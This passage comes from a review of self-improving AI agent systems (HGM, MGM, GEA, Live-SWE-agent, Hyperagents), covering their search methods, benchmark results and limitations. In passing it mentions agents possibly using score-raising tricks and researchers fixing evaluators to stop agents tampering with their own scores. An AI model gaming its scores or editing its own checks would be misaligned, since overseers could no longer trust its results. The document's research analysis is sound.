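A solves more problems than B, but both of A's children are worse than A and both of B's are better than B. Perhaps A's code contains a trick that raises its score but makes the code hard to edit. B is the better parent when judged by its clade. B1 and B2 are also candidates and have higher estimates, but those estimates come from a third as many tests.

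The estimate has two limitations. An agent with no children is the only member of its clade, so HGM has to rely on the agent's own score, as the DGM does. The estimate is also an average, whereas CMP concerns the best member, so a clade with one excellent agent and many poor ones would get a low estimate. HGM reduces this problem by running more tests on agents that do well, which gives them more weight in the average.

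Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with exact CMP values could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, each edit uses one unit of budget, and finding proofs uses none. The last assumption removes the main obstacle to Schmidhuber's design. The theorem covers only exact values, so it gives no guarantee for a search that estimates them.

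### Whether to create an agent or run another test

The DGM tests each new agent on a batch of problems as soon as it is created. An agent that fails the first nine problems is still tested on the rest, while a more promising older agent gets no further tests. HGM instead decides at every step whether to create a new agent or run one test on an existing agent.

If HGM has run N tests, it creates an agent when the archive holds no more than N^0.6 agents. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800. The choice of agent uses Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method:

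1. To choose a parent, HGM draws a random number for each agent from the distribution Beta(τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures)), using the results of the agent's clade. This distribution covers the plausible success rates, and it is wide when there are few results. The agent with the highest number edits a copy of its own code.
2. To choose an agent to test, HGM does the same with each agent's own results. The winner attempts one more problem.
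3. HGM adds the result to the totals of that agent and all its ancestors.
4. When the budget runs out, HGM returns the agent with the best success rate on a cautious estimate, so a few lucky passes are not enough to win.

The factor τ starts at 1 and rises as the budget is used up. This narrows the distributions, so the search explores widely at first and later concentrates on the leading candidates. If A and B were the only candidates and τ were 1, B would win about 78% of the draws based on clade results, while A would win about 80% of the draws based on each candidate's own results.

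HGM runs many of these steps in parallel, which introduces a bias. Agents usually finish easy problems first, so agents with few results look better than they are. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tests and then do much worse. They found that the bias almost disappeared after 50 tests, but 800 tests spread over about 55 agents average only 15 each, so the bias probably affected many choices.

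### HGM compared with the DGM and SICA

For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent, the same models and a limit of 800 tests. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 edited the agents and the cheaper GPT-5 mini solved the problems. On Polyglot, they used two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder for the same two roles.

| | Starting agent | SICA | DGM | HGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
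| SWE-bench Verified, 60 problems | 40.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Processor hours | | did not finish | 1,231 | 517 |
| Polyglot | 20.3% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Processor hours | | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

HGM beat the DGM on SWE-bench by two problems out of 60, which could easily be luck. It also led on Polyglot, but again by a small margin, so the evidence that it finds better agents is suggestive at most. SICA's SWE-bench result is not a fair comparison because its prompts became too long for the model and it stopped improving after 360 tests.

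The difference in processor time is much larger, but it is weak evidence that HGM chooses better parents. HGM saves time by starting a new step as soon as a processor becomes free, and a version of the DGM that did the same might save much of that time too. Equal numbers of tests can also involve different amounts of effort. One agent that HGM produced had added a loop that makes several edits to its code in a single step, so it did more editing per step than other agents.

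### HGM compared with agents that people designed

Wang and colleagues then ran HGM on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, with a budget of 8,000 tests. The starting agent, whose only tool ran shell commands, solved 53.2% with GPT-5 mini. The best agent solved 61.4%, more than any human-designed agent using that model on the public leaderboard. The same problems had guided the search, so some of this gain may be specific to them.

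SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 problems, is a better test. It shares 93 problems with SWE-bench Verified, so the search had not used the other 207. SWE-agent, a human-designed, open-source agent, had the best officially checked result on this benchmark in September 2025.

| Agent and model | 207 unseen problems | All 300 problems |
|---|---|---|
| HGM's starting agent, GPT-5 mini | 34.8% | 44.0% |
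| SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| HGM's best agent, GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% | 56.7% |
| HGM's best agent, GPT-5 | 48.8% | 57.3% |

HGM's agent solved one more unseen problem than SWE-agent when both used GPT-5 mini. This supports the researchers' claim of human-level design only in the sense that the two agents did about equally well. HGM's agent also solved 11 more unseen problems than its starting agent, so the improvement carried over to problems outside the search. The models differ in the bottom two rows, so those rows can't be used to separate the agent's effect from the model's.

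### The Mendel Gödel Machine: more evidence for each edit

HGM changes which agent gets edited, but each edit still starts from one failed attempt at one problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, argue that this wastes most of the archive, which also records how the same agent did on other problems and how other agents did on the same problem. Their system, MGM, keeps HGM's sampling method and has three ways of preparing an edit:

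- Clonal mutation is the existing method, in which the agent studies one of its failures.
- Reaction-norm mutation shows the agent its attempts at two different problems, at least one of which it failed. The name comes from biology, where a reaction norm describes how one genotype develops in different environments.
- Cross-lineage hybridisation shows the agent its own attempt and an attempt at the same problem by an agent from another lineage.

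Suppose an agent fails an exercise in Rust. The log shows that it misread part of the instructions, wrote an unusually long function and never compiled its solution. Any of these could be the cause. If it also failed a Java exercise without compiling, and the two attempts have nothing else in common, the missing compilation step is the more likely cause. If an agent from another lineage solved the Rust exercise by compiling after every change, the failing agent can add a similar step to its own code. MGM does not copy code between agents, so the editing agent has to work out how to adapt the idea.

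MGM picks at random, with fixed weights, among the methods for which the archive has enough evidence. In hybridisation, if only one of the two agents solved the problem, MGM edits the other. If both failed, it edits the one from the stronger lineage. The edited agent may therefore differ from the sampled parent. MGM also tests agents more often on problems that some other agent has failed, which creates more overlap between lineages without adding tests.

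Liu and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why comparisons should help. An agent has L features, of which d are faulty, and a problem depends on k of them. The agent solves the problem only if all k work, so its chance of success is

((L − d)/L)ᵏ.

If a failed problem depends on ten features and one is faulty, a random choice among the ten finds the fault one time in ten. If a second failure has the same cause and the two problems share only four features, choosing among those four raises the chance to one in four. But if the failures have different causes, all four shared features may work, and the comparison leads the agent to look for the fault in the wrong place. The proof assumes this does not happen. In the accompanying simulations, the researchers set the advantage of comparative edits themselves, so only real experiments can show whether a language model gains it.

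### Results and ablations of MGM

Liu and colleagues gave HGM and MGM the same starting agent, the same model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B), 200 tests and 24 edits. Running times were similar, and the different kinds of edit used broadly similar amounts of text. The researchers then tried the resulting agents on other benchmarks and with two DeepSeek models.

| Test | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
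| SWE-bench Verified, 60 problems | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60-exercise subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench agents with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench agents with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

MGM did better in every row. Its lead is only three problems on SWE-bench Verified but about nine on Polyglot. Its Polyglot agent also scored 93.3% on the full set of 225 exercises. Most of these were not used in the search, so there is no sign that the agent had merely adapted to the 60 exercises.

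The ablations make the cause of this advantage less clear. On the Polyglot subset, MGM scored 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridisation. HGM, which has neither, scored 77.9%. Adding one of the new methods therefore made no clear difference, while adding both raised the score by 15 points. The two methods may depend on each other, or the full run may have been lucky. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how many times they could repeat the searches. The ablations also do not show how much MGM gains from testing agents more often on problems that others have failed.

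### Group-Evolving Agents: sharing experience between lineages

In the DGM, when one lineage develops a useful tool, other lineages don't get it unless they invent it themselves. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets lineages share tools by choosing several parents at once, two in the experiments, and giving each parent the group's combined records.

The choice of parents depends on performance and novelty. Let zᵢ be a list with a 1 for every test problem that agent i solved and a 0 for every other. The distance between two agents is

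d(i, j) = 1 − (zᵢ · zⱼ)/(|zᵢ| |zⱼ|).

Two agents that each solve four problems, with two in common, are 0.5 apart. An agent's novelty is its average distance from its four nearest neighbours, and its rank depends on

score = success rate × √novelty.

An agent with a success rate of 50% and a novelty of 0.36 scores 0.30, higher than the 0.24 for an agent with a success rate of 60% and a novelty of 0.16. Unlike the DGM's formula, this one measures whether an agent solves different problems from the others.

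The shared records contain each parent's past code changes, a failed attempt at a problem, the log and the test results. As in the DGM, o1 reads the records and suggests changes, and each parent then edits its own code. A group of two parents produces two children.

Weng and colleagues compared their system, GEA, with their own implementation of the DGM. Both produced the same number of agents with the same models, at an estimated cost of $13,000 per run on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot. GEA scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3% for the DGM. HGM also scored 56.7% in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, but with different models.

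GEA and the DGM may not have been scored on the same SWE-bench problems. The DGM's 56.7% matches 34 problems out of 60 but no whole number out of 500, while GEA's 71.0% matches 355 out of 500 but no whole number out of 60. GEA therefore appears to have been scored on the full benchmark and the DGM on a 60-problem subset. Both systems also switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the SWE-bench run, so scaffold changes cannot account for all of GEA's rise from 20.0% to 71.0%.

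Weng and colleagues also found more direct evidence that tools spread. They identified nine useful tools that appeared during the searches. GEA's best agent had eight of them, five of which came from different parents, while the DGM's best agent had five. In another experiment, they put bugs into agents by hand. GEA repaired them in 1.4 iterations on average, and the DGM needed 5. This test favoured sharing, because the faulty agent in GEA had a working relative to learn from. Neither experiment separates the effect of sharing from that of choosing parents by novelty.

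### Live-SWE-agent: new tools during the task

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, do without the long search. They start with mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that lets a language model run shell commands. They add instructions for making tools, which are scripts that the model writes and then runs. After every step, the model also gets a reminder to consider whether a new tool would help.

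Some of Live-SWE-agent's tools are general. One replaces text in a file and prints a warning if the text is missing, whereas the standard `sed` command makes no change and reports no error. Others suit a single problem, such as a script that makes MARC library catalogue records readable. Live-SWE-agent discards its tools when the task ends, so it has no archive or descendants and carries nothing over to the next problem. Xia and colleagues suggest that future versions save useful tools as skills.

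They compared the agent with mini-SWE-agent on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, using the same model for both.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 to $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 to $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 to $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 to $0.48 |

Each gain is modest, but all four models improved and the cost barely changed for three of them. In an ablation on 50 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% without tool-making, 64% with the initial instructions alone and 76% with the reminders as well. The reminders seem to matter, though the total gain was 14 points on this small sample and only 4.8 on the full benchmark.

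The method also needs a capable model. On the same 50 problems, GPT-5 Nano's score fell from 44% to 14%, because it often got stuck in a loop and did not understand why it should make tools. Similarly, weaker models in STOP made their improvers worse.

### Scores with the same model

Xia and colleagues report that their agent solved 65.0% of the 60 SWE-bench problems on which HGM scored 56.7%. But HGM's search started from a weak agent that solved 40%, so the gap does not show that making tools during a task works better than evolving an agent. Several of these systems used the same models on the full benchmark, so those results allow a closer comparison.

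| Agent on SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 59.8% | 70.6% |
| HGM's best agent | 61.4% | not reported |
| GEA's best agent | not reported | 71.0% |
| Live-SWE-agent | 63.0% | 75.4% |

HGM's best agent beat the 100-line program by eight problems out of 500, after a search that used 8,000 tests on the same benchmark. GEA's best agent beat the program by two, assuming its score covers the full benchmark. Much of these searches' gains therefore came from repairing a weak starting agent, as with the DGM. The comparison is imperfect because the teams set different limits on time and cost.

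The successors cannot all be ranked from their published scores. MGM's starting agent solved 68.3% of the 60-problem subset with Qwen3.6, more than HGM's finished agent had solved with GPT-5 mini, so comparing the final scores from their separate papers is a poor way to judge the two search methods. MGM beat HGM when both had the same model and budget, but that experiment used a quarter as many tests as HGM's own comparison with the DGM, and HGM might benefit more from a longer search. Weng and colleagues compared GEA with only one other self-improving system, the DGM, and the human-designed agents in their comparison ran on GPT-5 instead of Claude. In all these systems, people wrote the rules for choosing parents or prompting edits, whereas Hyperagents lets agents edit part of the improvement procedure.

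## Hyperagents: making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) relies on agents getting better at editing themselves as they get better at coding. This does not hold for other kinds of task. An agent that gets better at judging research papers or writing poetry has learned little that would help it rewrite its own Python code.

The DGM's agents also cannot edit the step that diagnoses their failures and requests changes. The prompt for this step refers to bug reports and hidden software tests, so it suits only coding. Engineers can rewrite it for each new kind of task, but lead author Jenny Zhang argues in VentureBeat's *Meta researchers introduce hyperagents to unlock self-improving AI for non-coding tasks* that the system then improves only as fast as people can maintain it. Adding another program to improve this step would not solve the problem, because the agents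 could not edit that program either.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues instead put the meta agent inside the program it edits. They call the combined program a hyperagent. DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H) is their version of the DGM built from hyperagents.

### One program with two jobs

The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent sends the task to a language model in a single call and returns the answer. Its meta agent can run shell commands and edit files, and its prompt is one sentence telling it to modify any part of the code. It also receives the location of earlier agents' results and the number of iterations left.

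In each iteration, DGM-H picks a parent from the archive using nearly the same formula as the DGM. The parent's meta agent then edits a copy of the whole program, called the child, and can change the task agent, the meta agent or both. DGM-H tests the child's task agent and adds the child to the archive if it runs. If the child later becomes a parent, its own version of the meta agent makes the next edit.

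Suppose a hyperagent reviews papers but gets no credit because it writes a paragraph where the evaluator expects "accept" or "reject". One possible edit corrects the format and immediately raises the score. Another gives the meta agent a function that lists the most common errors in past results. This doesn't change the score, but the next edit starts from better information and is more likely to fix the format.

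DGM-H never measures the quality of a meta agent directly. It chooses parents based only on their task scores and number of children, so the second edit would not make its agent more likely to be chosen. A better meta agent spreads only if it happens to be chosen and its children then score well.

### What a hyperagent can and cannot edit

Zhang and colleagues draw the boundary as follows.

| Open to editing | Fixed |
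|---|---|
| Prompts and the code that reads the model's answers | The evaluator |
| Tools | The task data |
| Memory and logging | The foundation model |
| Error handling and control flow | The number of iterations |
| The number and order of calls to the model | The choice of parents, except in one side experiment |

Each iteration also has a time limit. The researchers kept the parts on the right fixed for safety, to stop agents from tampering with their own scores, and to make the runs comparable. They point out that every real system has some fixed boundary, even if it is only the hardware.

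The DGM's agents could already edit the tools and code they used to modify themselves. DGM-H's main addition is that agents can also change how they decide what to modify.

### The experiments

The researchers used four kinds of task:

- In coding, agents solved Polyglot exercises with the same models and number of iterations as in the DGM experiments.
- In paper review, agents predicted whether a leading machine-learning conference had accepted a paper.
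- In robot reward design, agents wrote a reward function, which a simulator then used to train a four-legged robot. The training task was to walk forward, and the held-out test was to raise the robot's torso as high as possible.
- In mathematics grading, agents graded solutions to olympiad problems, and the evaluator compared their grades with those of human experts. The researchers reserved this task for testing whether improvements carried over to a new field.

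Paper review and grading each had 100 training, 100 validation and 100 test tasks. The meta agent could see the training results, the validation scores guided the choice of parents, and the researchers used the test tasks only for the final evaluation. This is a stronger design than the DGM's run on SWE-bench, which held out no problems from that benchmark.

Outside Polyglot, Claude 4.5 Sonnet made all the edits. It also wrote the reward functions, while GPT-4o reviewed the papers and o4-mini graded the mathematics.

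Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and report medians with 95% intervals, which they calculated by repeatedly resampling the five results. With so few runs, the intervals below stretch from the worst run to the best.

### Results in coding, paper review and robotics

On the full Polyglot benchmark, DGM-H raised its score from 0.084 to 0.267 (range 0.231 to 0.280), while the original DGM went from 0.142 to 0.307. DGM-H gained slightly more, but it started lower, and even its best run finished below the DGM's published result. On the 50 exercises used in the search, DGM-H rose from 0.140 to 0.340 (range 0.300 to 0.380), compared with a final score of 0.380 for the DGM. The researchers call the two systems comparable, which is fair for the gains but a little generous for the final scores.

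Each method worked on paper review and robotics in the same run of 100 iterations. The table gives scores on the held-out tests.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.510) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.090) |
| DGM customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570 to 0.650) | 0.348 (0.305 to 0.385) |
| DGM-H with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) |
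| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.560) | 0.116 (0.0 to 0.348) |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |
| Solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The customised DGM is the most demanding comparison for DGM-H among the self-improving systems. The researchers rewrote its fixed prompt to diagnose failures on any task, not just coding. DGM-H had higher medians on both tests, but the differences were not statistically significant. Even equal performance would be useful, because DGM-H did not need the rewritten prompt.

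In the robotics test, the obvious reward is the height of the torso. A robot trained on this reward stands as tall as it can and stays still, which scores 0.348. Jumping scores higher, but the robot first has to crouch, and that lowers its reward. Standing tall is therefore a local optimum, like the dead ends in Lehman and Stanley's maze. DGM-H's agents almost always wrote rewards that led to jumping, while the customised DGM's agents often wrote rewards that led only to standing.

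The improved agents owed much of their success to detailed instructions. In one run, the 39th generation told the paper reviewer to be "rigorous and critical", but this proved unreliable. The 54th instead told it to look for weaknesses using a checklist and then apply fixed rules to reach a decision. For robotics, the eighth generation added a list of the variables available in the simulator. Earlier agents had written rewards that failed because they used nonexistent variables.

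### What the zero scores mean

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agents learned about judging papers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute part of the early improvement to fixing it.

Guessing would have scored about 0.5. One agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, which suggests that about half the papers had been accepted. The rise from about 0.5 to 0.710 is therefore a more informative measure of DGM-H's progress. Some of that rise could come from GPT-4o having memorized public decisions, which the researchers did not control for. The score also measures only agreement with past decisions, so it doesn't show whether the agents can write a good review.

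The format problem affects the ablations too. With a fixed meta agent, even the best of five runs scored only 0.130 in paper review, well below guessing, so most of its answers were probably still unusable. The comparison shows that editable meta agents were much better at fixing the format problem, but it is weaker evidence that they were better at improving an agent that already worked.

The testing rules made the obstacle worse. An agent that got none of its first ten papers right did not go on to the full training set for either task, and scored zero on everything it had not attempted. An agent that had learned to write good reward functions could therefore get a low overall score because its paper reviews were in the wrong format.

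The researchers report that DGM-H significantly outperformed the original DGM and both reduced versions in a paired statistical test (p < 0.05). If they paired the five runs of each method, the exact two-sided version of the test could not give a p-value below 0.0625, even if DGM-H won every pair, so they must have used a one-sided test or an approximation. The ranges are more convincing, because DGM-H's worst run on each task beat every run of the other three methods.

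The methods also ran for the same number of iterations but may have used different amounts of computation. An evolved meta agent can call the language model more often within one iteration, while a fixed one cannot change how it works. The researchers estimate that a 100-iteration run on the two tasks used about 84 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, but they did not compare the methods with computation held equal.

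### Measuring the ability to improve: improvement@k

To measure how good a meta agent is at improving other agents, Zhang and colleagues introduce improvement@k, or imp@k. They give a meta agent M a starting task agent A, let it create up to k new task agents, and calculate

imp@k = score of the best new task agent − score of A.

M can build on its earlier attempts but stays fixed throughout. The researchers choose the best new agent by its validation score, then use its test score in the formula. If A scores 0.10 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.45, imp@50 is 0.35.

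The measure treats a rise from 0.0 to 0.1 as equal to a rise from 0.7 to 0.8, although the second is usually harder. The researchers note this difference but consider it unimportant when they compare meta agents that start from similar scores. The difference matters more when the starting score is zero because of a formatting error, since a simple fix can then produce a large gain.

### Moving a meta agent to a new field

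The researchers next tested whether hyperagents from the paper-review and robotics runs could produce good mathematics graders. From each of the five runs they chose one hyperagent, based on how much its descendants had improved on it. They gave each candidate i a growth score:

G(i) = (1/|D|) · Σ (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6ᵈ, summed over its descendants j.

Here D is the set of descendants, α is an agent's score, and d is the number of generations between i and j. Suppose an agent scores 0.4 and has two children, which score 0.5 and 0.3, and one grandchild, which scores 0.7. Its growth score is (0.1 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.36)/3 = 0.036. Like the Huxley-Gödel Machine, this method evaluates an agent by its descendants, but it uses their gains over the agent instead of their success rate. A weak agent has an advantage because its descendants have more room to improve.

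The chosen hyperagents all started at 0.0 in mathematics grading. After 50 iterations with their meta agents fixed, the best graders they produced had a median score of 0.630. To find out which half of the program was responsible, the researchers also transferred the task agent and the meta agent separately, each paired with the original version of the other.

| What they transferred | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
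|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The most important comparison is between transferring neither half and transferring only the meta agent. Both started with the same task agent, so the difference came from the meta agent. The worst run with an evolved meta agent scored 0.55, and the best run with the original scored 0.13. This is much more direct evidence than the DGM's ablations that the ability to improve had itself improved, and it comes from a field that the evolved meta agents had not practised on.

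The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the original task agent again failed by giving its answers in the wrong format. The original meta agent rarely fixed this in 50 attempts, perhaps because its one-sentence prompt didn't tell it to study past results. The evolved meta agents may have succeeded largely because they had learned to check the results before making changes. That is a useful general skill, but a person could have included that instruction in the first prompt. Starting from a grader that already used the right format would show how much else the meta agents had learned.

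The researchers also transferred agents from the customised DGM, which had a median imp@50 of 0.0 (0.0 to 0.010). This test was probably unfavourable to the DGM because its agents had relied on instructions customised for paper review and robotics, and the researchers report no version customised for mathematics grading.

### The tracker and memory that the agents wrote

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to general tools that the hyperagents added to their own code. One of these, a performance tracker, records each generation's score, task and time. Once it has ten scores, it calculates a trend by subtracting the average of the previous five from the average of the latest five, so a positive number means that recent agents are doing better.

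Another tool was a memory file for conclusions and plans. In one run, the hyperagent noted there that generation 55 had the best accuracy in paper review, 63%, but accepted only 38% of the papers it should have. Generation 64 was slightly less accurate, at 61%, but accepted 64% of them. The hyperagent proposed combining "gen55's critical reasoning with gen64's balance". It later recorded that generation 66 accepted 94% of all papers and that accuracy had fallen to 52%. It then wrote clearer criteria for rejecting papers and told the reviewer to reject borderline ones.

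These notes could be wrong. The memory file gives 53% as generation 64's acceptance rate, but another summary gives it as the rejection rate. The other figures show that 53% is the acceptance rate. A persistent memory can therefore pass mistakes as well as discoveries to later agents.

Hyperagents also wrote code to detect when a reviewer was giving nearly all papers the same verdict, and to plan according to the number of iterations left. One version suggested fundamental changes when more than five remained and only cautious fixes when two or fewer did.

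The researchers had not asked for any of these tools, but logs, trend calculations and memory files are common in software, and the language model had probably seen many examples in training. The researchers also supplied the number of remaining iterations from the start. They did not remove the tracker or the memory to see whether the transfer would still work, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

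### Whether the improvements compound

If improvements compound, a better meta agent should produce an even better one, and later gains should come more easily. Zhang and colleagues tested part of this idea by running the full DGM-H on mathematics grading for 200 iterations, this time letting the meta agents keep changing. Runs that started from transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 (0.550 to 0.720), compared with 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680) for runs that started from the original agent.

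The difference equals three more correct grades out of 100 and is not statistically significant. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* also points this out. The researchers report that the transferred agents improved faster at first, so earlier experience may save time without producing a much better final result.

Comparing this result with the previous experiment makes compounding look even weaker. Transferred hyperagents had reached 0.630 after 50 iterations with fixed meta agents. After 200 iterations with meta agents that could improve, the median was only 0.640. The task may have left little room for improvement, since ProofAutoGrader, a grader designed by people, scored 0.670 on the same test. But these results provide no evidence that the later meta agents were better at improving agents than the ones transferred at the start.

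The researchers also combined ProofAutoGrader with a transferred meta agent. After 200 iterations, the best version scored 0.700 on the test. On the full benchmark, it raised the share of correct grades from 56.1% to 60.1%, mainly by recognising more solutions that were partly or almost correct, though it recognised fewer fully correct ones. This shows that DGM-H can improve a good existing program, but the researchers report no matching run with the original meta agent, so it is unclear how much the transfer contributed.

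Zhang told VentureBeat that hyperagents keep their improvements to the improvement process, "allowing progress to compound across tasks". The transfer experiment supports the claim that hyperagents keep these improvements. To show that progress compounds, the researchers would need to measure imp@k for a series of meta agents, each developed from the last, and find that it keeps rising. They compared only the original meta agents with those from one earlier set of runs.

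Zhang and colleagues write that DGM-H could support self-accelerating progress, but their experiments do not establish that this has happened. Performance levelled off within a few hundred iterations. They suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be responsible, and that a system might improve for longer if it also generated new tasks, as OMNI-EPIC does.

### Letting agents choose the parents

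In a side experiment, the researchers also let hyperagents edit the rule for choosing parents. The rule started as random choice, and the search always used the version from the newest agent in the archive. They ran the experiment five times on paper review and robotics, and compared it with random choice throughout and with the usual hand-written formula.

The average test score across the two tasks started at 0.030. It reached 0.428 (0.407 to 0.432) with random choice, 0.491 (0.387 to 0.512) with the editable rule and 0.532 (0.384 to 0.586) with the hand-written formula. None of the differences between the three methods was significant. Random choice did surprisingly well, which suggests that much of the improvement did not depend on choosing parents carefully.

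Within a few iterations of every run, the agents replaced random choice with a version of a well-known bandit method called the upper confidence bound. It adds a bonus to each agent's score:

bonus = c × √(ln(N + 1)/(n + 1)),

where N is the total number of children in the archive, n is the number that this agent has, and c sets the strength of the bonus. With 20 children in total, an agent that has none gets a bonus of 1.74c, while one that has ten gets 0.53c.

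Later versions added bonuses for variety and for recent agents, and some explored more when progress slowed. Zhang and colleagues think these additions made the rules too complicated and too sensitive to their settings. Another possible problem is that the newest agent controlled the choice regardless of its score, so a bad edit could take effect immediately. The researchers also propose letting agents change how the system evaluates them, but the evaluator stayed fixed in this experiment.

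## What each system changes, what it leaves fixed, and where the boundaries lie

Hyperagents can rewrite the program that edits them, but Zhang and colleagues fixed the tasks, the foundation model and the evaluator. The other systems also have fixed parts, though not always the same ones. In the table below, "changed" means a part changes during a run, and "fixed" means it stays as people set it. A dash means the system has no such part.

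The task agent column leaves out weights, which have their own column. For AlphaEvolve, it covers the program the system is improving. The meta agent column covers whatever makes the improvements, including ordinary training code. The selection rule decides which tasks or programs the system keeps and builds on. A later part of this section explains the last two rows, which describe systems that change a language model's weights.

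| System | Tasks | Skills | Task agent | Meta agent | Weights | Selection rule | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POET | changed | – | fixed | fixed | changed | fixed | fixed |
| Voyager | changed | changed | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| SIMA 2 | changed | – | fixed | fixed | changed | fixed | fixed |
| OMNI-EPIC | changed | – | fixed | fixed | changed (robot only) | fixed | changed |
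| Absolute Zero | changed | – | fixed | fixed | changed | fixed | fixed |
| R-Zero | changed | – | fixed | fixed | changed | fixed | changed |
| Gödel machine (theory) | fixed | – | changed | changed | – | changed | changed, after a proof |
| STOP | fixed | – | changed | changed | fixed | changed | fixed |
| Gödel Agent | fixed | – | changed | changed | fixed | changed | fixed |
| Meta Agent Search, AlphaEvolve | fixed | – | changed | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |
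| Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and its successors HGM, MGM and GEA | fixed | – | changed | partly | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| SICA | fixed | – | changed | changed | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Live-SWE-agent | fixed | changed, then discarded | fixed | fixed | fixed | – | fixed |
| DGM-Hyperagents | fixed | – | changed | changed | fixed | fixed, except in a side experiment | fixed |
| SEAL | fixed | – | fixed | partly | changed | fixed | fixed |
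| 27-billion-weight model | fixed | – | fixed | fixed | changed | fixed | fixed |

The DGM's agents can edit the tools they use for editing, but not the step that determines what they change, so the table marks their meta agent as "partly" changed.

No existing system changes both its tasks and its whole meta agent. POET and its successors invent tasks but improve their agents by a fixed procedure. STOP, SICA and DGM-Hyperagents rewrite their improvement procedures but work on tasks that people chose.

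The evaluator is the part that changes least often. It does change in OMNI-EPIC, where a language model writes a new success check for each task, and in R-Zero, which uses the answers of a model in training as the standard. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks evaluators from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's opinion of its own work. It reports that self-improvement has worked best with the highest-ranked evaluators. One person classified the papers, largely with automatic rules, so the exact counts are less reliable than the overall pattern.

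### Open-ended search or optimisation on a benchmark

Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursive self-improvement. A bounded system improves against a fixed, external evaluator, while an open-ended one also changes the criteria or the process of improvement and has no fixed external standard. They place nearly all the papers in their survey in the bounded category. The DGM belongs there too, because it measures every agent on the same benchmark.

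A search can still be open-ended when its evaluator is fixed. POET's range of acceptable scores never changes, but POET applies it to the current walkers, so the courses that fall within the range get harder as the walkers improve. The DGM's standard doesn't rise as its agents improve. Its benchmark has a fixed number of problems, and no agent can score above 100%.

The best argument for calling the DGM open-ended is that its archive keeps low-scoring agents that may lead to better ones. There is also no limit on the programs that agents can write. For a time, a programmer watching a run could probably find the new agents both surprising and instructive, which is what Hughes and colleagues require of an open-ended system.

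However, the benchmark determines which lineages grow. Suppose an agent learned to write clear documentation, which no hidden test checks. The DGM would keep this agent but would be no more likely to choose it as a parent. The search can produce skills that the benchmark doesn't measure, but it doesn't select for them.

The DGM is therefore best described as benchmark optimisation that uses a method from open-ended search. Lehman and Stanley similarly used novelty search to get a robot to a goal they had chosen. The DGM would have a stronger claim to be open-ended if it also generated new programming problems as its agents improved.

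### Improving another program or improving oneself

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) classes Meta Agent Search and AlphaEvolve as direct precursors of recursive self-improvement rather than complete examples, because their search procedure stays fixed. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) argues that such systems can make AI training cheaper without making the research that finds these savings more efficient. Further progress therefore takes more and more effort as the remaining improvements get harder to find.

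Whether a system improves itself also depends on what counts as part of it. The DGM improves itself if the system includes o1, the model that generates instructions for what a DGM agent should change. Otherwise, the agent is carrying out another program's instructions. AlphaEvolve improves itself only if the system includes Google's engineers and the training of Gemini.

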